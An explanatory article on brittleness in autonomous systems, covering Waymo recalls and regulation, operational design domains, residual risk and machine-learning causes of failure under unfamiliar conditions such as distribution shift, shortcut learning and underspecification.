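# Brittleness in autonomous systems and the acceptable rate of remaining failures

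## Autonomous systems and the conditions they are built for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts on a task without a human directing each step. Driverless cars are the best documented example. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the cities where it operates. But in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they kept driving into active construction zones, as The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A system can do better than people in the conditions it meets most often and still fail in one that a competent driver would usually handle.

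### What makes a system autonomous

Some autonomous systems are decades old. Trains on the Docklands Light Railway in London run without a driver, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts them as autonomous because they can operate independently of human control. Newer systems, such as cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with people, are harder to make safe. Their surroundings are complex, change quickly and are only partly visible to their sensors, and no one can specify their task in full. A person driving from York to London decides many details on the way, such as when to let a bus out or how to get round a closed road. Developers who give that journey to a machine also leave those decisions to it, though it lacks the understanding of the world that people develop as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues regard this as the most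 fundamental problem in assessing the safety of such systems.

An autonomous system can be described as a loop with four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For instance, a barometer senses air pressure, and software calculates altitude from the reading after correcting for the weather. In a car, cameras and radar supply the measurements. Software infers from them that a shape is a cyclist drifting left, chooses a path and applies the brakes. The scene has then changed, and the loop starts again. Developers often use machine learning for the "understand" step, training the software on examples instead of writing the rules themselves.

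Errors can enter at different steps of this loop, as two recalls from the spring of 2026 illustrate. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* concerns a perception error in which cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway work zones. Better cameras might have helped there. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Judging by that description, these cars perceived the road roughly correctly but made the wrong decision, so better cameras would have done little to prevent the error.

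### Driver assistance and driving without a driver

A car with driver assistance and a car with no driver can behave in the same way, but they differ in who is responsible for the driving. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts road vehicles into six levels in its standard J3016. At level 0 the person does all the driving. Level 1 adds help with steering or speed and level 2 adds help with both, but the person is still the driver and has to watch the road at all times. At level 3 the system does all the driving in limited conditions, while a person stays ready to take over on request. A level 4 car needs no one ready to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions it is built for. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, give the example of rain that becomes too heavy for the car's sensors,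 which the car itself should recognize and respond to by coming to a safe stop. A level 5 car would drive itself wherever a human could drive.

A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask what job the people in the car have. NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, reserves the word "passengers" for occupants who have no driving or supervising to do. When Waymo applied to test driverless cars in California in 2018, it stated that everyone on board, including its own employees, would be a passenger only. Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area does not meet that test because a human sits in the driver's seat. Electrek (2026) quoted Pat Tsen, a senior official at the California Public Utilities Commission, saying that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Her point does not depend on how good Tesla's software is. With a supervisor at the wheel, the crash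 record reflects both the software and the human, so it is weak evidence about what the software would do alone.

An earlier meeting in the workshop series that Thieme and colleagues edited concluded that scales of autonomy probably oversimplify what humans do at the higher levels. A level 4 taxi, for example, has no human responsible for the driving, but office staff can help it remotely, and California now sets licensing and training standards for these staff.

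### The operational design domain

Level 4 is meaningful only with a stated operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which the makers intend the system to work. McDermid and colleagues use a broader term, "operational domain model", to cover ships, drones and care robots too.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a wide domain that covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog but excludes widespread snow or ice on the road, at least for cars without a driver. The domain is also limited geographically, and Waymo validates its system before starting driverless service in a new area. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that, in practice, the cars travel only on roads the company has already mapped.

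Other companies have set much tighter limits. According to the California DMV's (2025) list, Mercedes-Benz had permission to deploy its system on certain freeways and highways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour, but not on flooded highways or in heavy fog or snowstorms. Nuro's vehicles could run at any hour, but only at 25 to 35 miles per hour and in nothing worse than light rain and moderate fog.

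A domain is the maker's own claim about the conditions a system is designed for, so a wide domain does not prove wide competence. Mercedes-Benz ruled out flooded highways in advance. Waymo's wording, "all rain, fog, and other conditions", contains no such exception, and flooded lanes proved to be a problem. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps on all affected vehicles by April 20, 2026, while it was still working on a permanent repair. Regulators can also change the limits. The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the department restrict where a company's cars go, how fast, in what weather and in what numbers. The freeway order removed a whole class of road that Waymo had listed as within its domain.

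Keeping a car inside its domain is a separate problem. The California DMV (2025) proposed that makers certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their stated domain. This is fairly easy for geographic boundaries, since the car tracks its own position, but harder for weather. A car can stay off icy roads only if the car or its support staff can tell that the road is icy, and they may find out late. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended domain, and ask developers to plan for when it does not.

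A system can also fail when it is well within the conditions it was built for. Thieme and colleagues describe more than half a dozen robotaxis that stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street in June 2022 while operating within their permitted conditions. The cars blocked traffic for a couple of hours until employees came to move them.

### Closed tracks and city streets

Engineers can make a system safer by improving the machine or by controlling its surroundings. The Docklands railway relies heavily on controlling its surroundings. Barriers keep people off the track, and a signalling system controls when each train moves. McDermid and colleagues report that railways of this type have good safety records. Warehouse robots that carry shelves across a fenced floor work on the same principle. Staff stay outside the fence, the floor is flat and dry, the routes are reserved for the robots,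 and one computer tracks all of them.

Nobody controls a city street to that degree. The following are fixed, or nearly so, on the track and the warehouse floor, and can change on the street from one trip to the next:

- Who and what is in the way. Pedestrians, cyclists, dogs and delivery vans all turn up unannounced, and so do crowds. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, mentioned disruption involving Waymo's cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.
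- The layout of the road. Crews move cones, close ramps and remove lane markings, and the car then has to cope with a map that, as Fox News put it, "no longer matches the road".
- Who gives the orders. A train follows one signalling system. A car follows the traffic lights until a police officer waves it through against them. Waymo issued a recall over this after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.
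- Rules that switch on and off. When a school bus puts out its stop arm, a lane that was open a second ago is closed.
- The road surface and the view. Rain falls on railways too, but a train does not have to find its lane through it.
- Services that the car takes for granted. Some of Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

The two settings differ in degree, and a freeway falls between them. Its designers excluded crossings and pedestrians, so it is more regular than a city street except when a crew closes a lane. Authorities can also add some structure to an open setting. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone by electronic message, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This helps only with emergencies that someone has already reported.

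The hazards an autonomous system presents can depend more on its setting than on its design. McDermid and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home and a physically identical one that works in a factory. The two present different hazards and need different precautions, so a safety record from the factory would not show whether the robot is safe in the home.

### Residual risk

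Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after a developer has applied safety measures. The usual definition of safety allows for this risk. Thieme and colleagues describe a safe system as one that does not cause injury or loss of life above a "tolerable" level.

In an open setting this remainder cannot be zero, even with careful engineering. Nobody can list every situation in advance. McDermid and colleagues think that developers of complex systems can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, which leaves the worry that they have not thought of enough scenarios. Sensors also miss things. A camera cannot see a child behind a parked van, and a moving car needs some distance to stop. Other people make mistakes too, and a driverless car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Developers also face a trade-off in the software. If they make a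 system quicker to treat a doubtful shape as an obstacle, it will miss fewer real obstacles but brake more often for shadows and plastic bags, which is dangerous when traffic is close behind.

Even a low crash rate leads to many injuries when a fleet drives enough miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At that rate, they would have been in about 180 crashes in which somebody was hurt, including those that other drivers caused.

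Testing cannot show that the rate is zero either. The California DMV requires makers of ordinary-sized cars to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain before they apply to deploy. If a car finishes those miles without an injury crash, a standard statistical rule of thumb gives the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence as three divided by the number of miles. That is 60 injury crashes per million miles, so the car could still be about sixteen times worse than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is 3.77 per million miles. More miles without an injury crash would lower this upper limit, but never to zero. California also requires other evidence, including a structured safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use).

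Closed systems also have residual risk, since doors jam and people climb fences, but a metro's engineers can list most of what might go wrong and address each item. In open environments, the surest way to reduce the remaining risk is to shrink the operating domain, which makes the system less useful. Keeping cars off freeways, for example, prevents crashes in freeway work zones, and keeping them in the depot would prevent all their crashes on the road.

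A useful autonomous system in an open setting will sometimes fail, which raises two questions. The first is why good performance in familiar conditions does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The second is what rate and kinds of remaining failure are acceptable if a system reduces total harm but injures some people who would have been safe with a human in charge.

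## What brittleness means and how it differs from unreliability

A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply once conditions pass the limits its makers built or trained it for. Engineers borrowed the word from materials science. A glass rod carries a growing load with hardly any visible change and then snaps, whereas a copper rod bends first. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999) define an engineered system's brittleness as its "hardness" divided by its "ductility", where hardness is its performance within its tolerances and ductility is its performance outside them. By this definition, a developer can make a system more brittle by improving it. If a car gets better at driving on dry roads and stays the same on ice, the ratio rises.

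### Woods's definition

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, defines brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond the boundaries of what it can handle. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch at those boundaries by bringing in new resources or changing how it works. For example, after a mass-casualty accident, staff in a hospital emergency department may call in colleagues, postpone routine cases and treat the most urgent patients first, so that care continues, though it is worse than on a quiet day.

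Woods thinks that every system has boundaries, however successful it has been, and that surprises will eventually push it to them. The boundaries can also move, and the people in charge are often overconfident about where they lie. Woods adds in a lecture abstract, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, that systems as designed are more brittle than those people realize, but fail less often than their design would suggest because human workers fill the gaps. If so, removing those workers could lead to failures they used to prevent.

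Other writers use the word more loosely. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) defines brittleness much as Woods does, but its literature search found only two articles that mentioned brittleness in energy or transport systems, and neither defined it clearly. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions "outside a narrow set of assumptions". That would include a system whose performance declines slowly, which Woods's definition excludes. The difference matters in practice because a slow decline gives people some warning.

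### The expert systems of the 1980s

Computer scientists were already calling expert systems brittle in the 1980s. These programs applied hand-written if-then rules to a narrow subject such as diagnosing infections. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually could not detect when a case lay outside it.

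McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. On these infections, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but did not represent illness or death. McCarthy also mentions that MYCIN answered "unrecognized response" when a user typed in a bacterium that was new to it. That reply is unhelpful, but much safer than confidently recommending an incomplete treatment.

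Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as the trouble software has with problems its builders did not foresee. Their remedy was to spend a decade building a large store of everyday knowledge for programs to fall back on. Members of the project were still adding to it two decades later.

### Unreliability, attack and rigidity

An unreliable system fails in the conditions its makers designed it for, so whether a failure counts as unreliability or brittleness depends largely on how they describe those conditions. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that approves a car loan for someone who claims to be 18 and to have held the same job for 20 years. The paper calls the program brittle because it lacks the common sense to notice the contradiction. But people often mistype forms, so the program is unreliable if its makers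 meant it to handle applications as they arrive. If they meant it only for forms that a clerk had already checked, the typing error took it outside its limits, and the failure is one of brittleness.

The same ambiguity applies to the Waymo cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop. Waymo's stated domain included all rain, so by that definition the failure occurred within design conditions. Looking at when failures happen is more informative than relying on the stated domain. A brittle car's failures cluster when a particular condition appears, while those of a merely unreliable car are scattered over all its miles.

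A car's vulnerability to attack can look just like brittleness to its passengers. Cummings cites researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a vision algorithm to read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. She also describes vision software failing to read signs partly hidden by branches. She discusses both under brittleness, and either could make a car drive straight through a junction. But an attacker looks for an arrangement of stickers that works, and can look for another once engineers have fixed the problem, whereas branches hide signs by chance. Andrew Lohn, then a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) that anyone who knows a little about cars can drain the brake fluid, yet nobody calls cars brittle because of it. Laws against tampering also protect brakes, but they would not stop branches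 from hiding signs.

The technical problems do overlap. Lohn regards deliberately misleading inputs as one kind of unfamiliar input, and he expects some of the defences against them to help with snow or camera noise too. It would still be a mistake to judge how a car copes with bad weather from how easily a skilled attacker can fool it.

Rigidity also differs from brittleness. A rigid system keeps to a fixed set of responses when the situation calls for something else. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met a tractor-trailer backing up slowly. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, and it was involved in a crash. Trucks back up on city streets every day, so this was a normal driving situation. Even if the shuttle had better recognized what the truck driver wanted, it still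 could not have backed up.

A rigid system can be safe if its surroundings are simple enough, as on the Docklands railway. But rigidity can also contribute to brittleness, and Woods lists "getting stuck in outdated approaches" as one way graceful extensibility breaks down. His example is the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost after people working under production pressure discounted evidence that they were well outside the system's boundaries.

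### How two failure rates combine

An invented example shows why brittleness is hard to see in an overall safety record. Suppose that a driverless car fails once in a million miles in familiar conditions and once in 100 miles in unfamiliar ones. Call the share of unfamiliar miles p. The overall rate is then:

failure rate per mile = (1 − p) × familiar rate + p × unfamiliar rate

If one mile in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the familiar and unfamiliar miles each contribute about one failure per million miles driven, for a total of about two. So about half of all failures come from a ten-thousandth of the driving. Suppose the company then expands to a city with more roadworks, and the share of unfamiliar miles rises tenfold, to one in 1,000. The total rises to about 11 failures per million miles, although the car has not changed. An engineer who looked for a fault in the latest software update would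 not find one.

The table compares this car with three variants. The last two columns give total failures per million miles.

| Car | Familiar rate | Unfamiliar rate | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Ten times better in familiar conditions | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Ten times better in unfamiliar conditions | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
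| Same rate everywhere | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The original car is brittle, while the car that fails at the same rate everywhere is only unreliable. They have the same failure total in the original city, and the difference appears when the company moves them both. The two improved cars also have the same total at first, but after the move one fails about five times as often as the other. A company that measures its progress only in the original city has no reason to prefer the improvement that will make its cars fail less often after the move.

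Ordinary testing is a poor way to find the failure rate on unfamiliar miles. At the lower value of p, California's minimum of 50,000 test miles would include about five unfamiliar miles. Even if the system failed once per 100 unfamiliar miles, the chance of seeing such a failure would be only about 5%.

Bush and colleagues used a similar formula in 1999, weighting a system's value inside and outside its tolerances by the probability of each. Using only two categories is a simplification. Light snow and a blizzard are both unfamiliar to a car from Phoenix, but the blizzard is harder, so a fuller version would have a separate term for each degree of unfamiliarity. The formula is also not much use for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose how often the unfamiliar case comes up.

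### Lohn's challenge in 2020

By 2020 critics commonly called machine learning brittle, but Lohn questioned whether the word fit. He took it to mean that a system works very well within some bounds and breaks easily outside them. He doubted that either part was true of deep neural networks, the layered learning programs behind most image and speech recognition. He argued that they failed far too often for safety-critical work even on familiar data, and that on unfamiliar data they often got worse gradually, sometimes at a rate comparable to humans.

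Lohn used safety integrity levels as his standard for "very well". These are grades in industrial standards that correspond roughly to how rarely a safety function may fail. As he summarizes them, the levels in aviation run from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. Those for cars start at one in a million hours. A general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has a second scale for equipment used only occasionally, from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. Carmakers choose a level by considering how severe an injury could be, how likely the situation is and how easily someone could keep control. An airbag inflating for no reason is in the strictest class, and losing both rear lights is in the mildest. Lohn admits that reading the levels as plain failure rates is a simplification, and that some standards writers doubt anyone can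 put a meaningful number on software failure.

He then compared these levels with results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best classifiers of the time ranked the right label first for somewhat under 90% of images, and in their top five for somewhat under 100%. By either measure they failed more than once in 100 uses, which meets only the lowest level on the per-use scale. A driverless car has a much harder job because it processes images continuously. At ten images a second, its classifier could make only about one error in 36 million images to meet even the most lenient level in aviation.

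This comparison is harsh, since a car rarely crashes because of one misread image. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for example by adding independent backups, and that ImageNet classifiers already outperformed humans. His figures measure how far the components fell short of the standards, not how often a whole car would fail.

To test how image classifiers handle unfamiliar data, Lohn degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways, at ten levels of severity each. He blurred them, added noise, made them darker or brighter, and covered parts of them. He then ran five standard networks on the degraded pictures without retraining the networks. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* reports that the pattern of decline in accuracy varied. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance,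 while some other declines were more sudden. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch that covered the same area.

Lohn did not test people on these pictures, so his conclusion that the networks' decline was "not so starkly different from humans" is partly a judgement by eye. He also used a milder range for two kinds of noise because they were harder for the networks than for people, which makes the networks look somewhat more robust than they were.

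For speech, he could compare machine and human error rates. The developers of Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text system, reported the percentage of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Other Commonwealth accents | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| European accents | 18.4 | 12.8 |
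| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6 | 31.3 |

Lohn reads these results as a gradual decline, similar in size to the human one. That is fair for Indian accents, but with real background noise the machine's error rate was about four times its rate on clean reading, while the human rate only doubled. Lohn also notes that the developers may have trained the system on similar accents and noise, in which case the test conditions were at least partly familiar.

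### What later work supports

The part of Lohn's argument about familiar data has held up fairly well for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 24 months of new models brought only small improvements in overall reliability, though the models became much more capable. Larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent, so they were more likely to succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. This inconsistency is unreliability rather than brittleness because the task doesn't change between attempts.

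Driverless cars have done better than Lohn's figures for image classifiers might suggest. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be one about every 75,000 hours, including crashes that other drivers caused. That is still far more often than once in a million hours, but Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to one about every 13,000 hours, so people do not meet the standard either. The levels apply to functions such as braking and airbags, so they are not directly comparable with a crash rate for a whole car and its driver.

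Machines have improved relative to humans at recognising unfamiliar images. Lohn cited earlier tests in which people did better than machines on most kinds of degraded picture. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar to newer models, because the huge collections of web images used in training already contain them. They therefore invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. The people were students who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories, so this is weak evidence about whether people or machines would cope better with a confusing junction.

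It is less clear whether the decline is really smooth. Li and colleagues chose distortion strengths that would make accuracy fall gradually, so their results are not evidence that it does so naturally. The shape of such a curve depends on how the researcher spaces the steps. Lohn noticed this with his single large patch, where each equal increase in width covered a larger added area of the picture than the last. His tests also left objects in their usual positions, but Cummings cites work suggesting that a vision system may fail to recognize a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident, even when nothing blurs or covers it.

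A smooth decline in recognition can also produce an abrupt change in a car's behavior. Suppose the car's software brakes for an obstacle only when its confidence that the obstacle is real is at least 50%. As fog thickens, that confidence might fall from 52% to 48%, a very small change on a graph like Lohn's, and the car would no longer brake.

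## Why performance falls in unfamiliar conditions

Most software that recognizes objects or plans a path is a model that engineers have fitted to examples. The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a camera image, and produces an output, such as the label "cyclist". During training, a program compares the model's outputs with the right answers and nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average error:

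average training error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example n) / n

The developers then test the model on examples kept out of training, usually a random share of the same collection. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good result supports a prediction about average performance on future data from the same source. It does not guarantee performance on data from other sources.

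Braking distances show why performance falls in unfamiliar conditions. A car that needs 6 metres to brake to a stop from 20 miles per hour would need 13.5 metres from 30 miles per hour and 73.5 metres from 70, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. An engineer who has measurements only from 20 to 30 miles per hour might draw a straight line through the two end points. The line is accurate to within 40 centimetres throughout that range, and further tests there would confirm its accuracy. At 70 miles per hour, however, it gives 43.5 metres, which is 30 metres too short.

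An average also treats all errors alike. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training gives every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers weigh a failure by how often it happens and how severe it is. Mistaking a parked van for a parked truck can therefore count as much in training as missing a child. If developers have examples of the dangerous cases, they can give them extra weight or repeat them.

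### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets in use. Training fits the model only to the examples it is given, and its outputs in other situations are a by-product of that fit.

A shift can happen because a company moves its cars to a new city, because a sensor ages, or because the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets used to train detectors. A detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. Scooters are much faster than people on foot, so a car that predicts movement at walking pace will misjudge where the rider will be.

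*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured how much worse a driving model performed in a city it had not been trained on. The model, SparseDrive, turns camera images into a planned path. The researchers trained it only on the Boston drives in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, 0.01% of its planned paths would have led to a collision, compared with 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The average distance between the model's path and the human driver's path grew from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in the Singapore districts.

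Singapore drives on the left, so this is a large shift. The test also used recordings, so the model never controlled a car. Because Boston is the reference, the comparison does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the possibility that these districts are harder to drive in. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a better design, which tests two models in Boston, one trained only on data from Singapore and the other on data from both cities. It also notes that the standard nuScenes test mixes the two cities in both training and testing, so a good score on it is not evidence that a model can cope with a new city.

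### Shortcut learning

A model may rely on a cue that happened to work in training, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Training favours any cue that lowers the average error, whether or not it has much to do with the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink markings. Doctors had drawn them around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer very well in the training images but would be missing on new patients.

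Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shortcut of this kind using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health, then tested it on new patients from both places and on patients in Indiana. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

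The network used the hospital as a shortcut, since about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A second network could identify which of these two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other regions were also enough to identify the system. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each hospital system separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its score fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

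The researchers then deliberately varied the strength of the shortcut. Each training group had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and 5% overall had pneumonia. When the pneumonia cases were split evenly between the two systems, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same two systems but only 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut made the network look much better in its developers' own tests but probably made it worse elsewhere.

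This is good evidence because the groups differed only in where the sick patients came from. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also found no significant drop in two of the five ordinary comparisons between hospitals.

Collecting more images from the same two places would not remove the shortcut, because they would contain it too. Building a separate model for each hospital might not help either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell images from the wards and the emergency department apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model trained only on that hospital's images could still use the department as a shortcut.

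### Underspecification

In the X-ray study, the training data favoured the wrong cue. Sometimes the data favour no single cue, and many different models fit them equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The model that developers end up with then depends on incidental choices, such as the random numbers that set the parameters before training starts.

A simple epidemic model shows how different parameter values can fit the same early data but give very different predictions. The two unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease each day, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.1 per day, a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 fits the early case counts as well as a β of 0.6 with a D of 2. But under the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infected at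 the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second, so a health department would plan very differently for the two.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. The copies differed only in their random starting numbers. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT, which had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs, on heavily degraded versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average percentage of images that the copies labelled correctly, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

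| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also close to useless for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

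These results are better evidence that underspecification makes performance unpredictable than that it causes most of the loss. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images. The average fell by 56 percentage points, far more than the standard deviation of 2.4 points. The unpredictability still matters for certification. If a company tests its software in snow and then retrains it before release, the new version may match the old one on every routine test but behave differently in snow.

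### Failure to recognize an unfamiliar input

A car that could detect when something was unfamiliar could at least slow down or ask for help, but most classifiers have no built-in way to do this. A typical classifier calculates a score for each of its labels and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose that an image scores 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car". The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 94% for "pedestrian". Now suppose that a strange object matches every label badly and scores −6, −9 and −10. The result is again 94% for "pedestrian", because only the differences between the scores affect the percentages.

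In this respect MYCIN, which flagged bacteria that were new to it, had an advantage over a modern classifier.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a dangerous mistake. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the software mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. But the more unfamiliar inputs a car encounters, the more often its software will make mistakes, so they suggest monitoring for such inputs while the car is driving.

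D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's confidence can become unreliable even when ordinary tests show no problem. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On images from the four types of camera in the training data, the stated confidence of two copies matched their accuracy almost equally well. On images from a fifth type, which was not in the training data, the two copies differed markedly, so the confidence of at least one must have become a poor guide to its accuracy. The experiment was fairly small, with 287 images from the new camera.

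One common remedy is to run several models on the same input and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the image experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and on 51% of the unfamiliar ObjectNet photographs. But the copies agreed on the other 49%, and each copy labelled only 26% of all the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Two copies therefore gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of the photographs, and a monitor that relied on disagreement would have missed all of those. The same calculation for the larger BiT model also gives about 23%. Models that differ in more than their starting numbers might share fewer mistakes.

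### The long tail and the curse of rarity

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. On the road, examples include a sofa in the fast lane, a loose horse and a truck carrying a set of traffic lights.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think that people use the term "long tail" loosely. They see the essential problem as a combination of two things, not the shape of the tail. Dangerous events are rare, and a driving scene can vary in an enormous number of ways, from the weather to the behavior of each person in it. They call this combination the curse of rarity, and it means that a huge collection of driving data may contain very little information about danger.

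The difficulty comes from how training works. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates the change to the parameters that would reduce the error on each one, and applies the average of those changes. If one frame of video in a million shows a dangerous event, a batch of 1,000 frames has about a 0.1% chance of including one, so nearly all steps include no dangerous frames. When a dangerous frame appears, the program averages the change calculated for it with the changes for 999 ordinary frames.

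A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. Suppose that one frame in a million is dangerous, and that each ordinary frame pushes the parameters in a random direction about as strongly as a dangerous frame pushes them in a useful one. After n frames, the useful pushes add up to about n/1,000,000, while the random ones partly cancel and typically leave a remainder of about √n. The two are equal only when n reaches a trillion. If the program could ignore the ordinary frames, it would need only about a million frames, enough to contain one dangerous event on average. Liu and Feng prove a more general version of this result. At the same rate of dangerous events, including the ordinary data makes the variance of the estimated change at least a million times larger.

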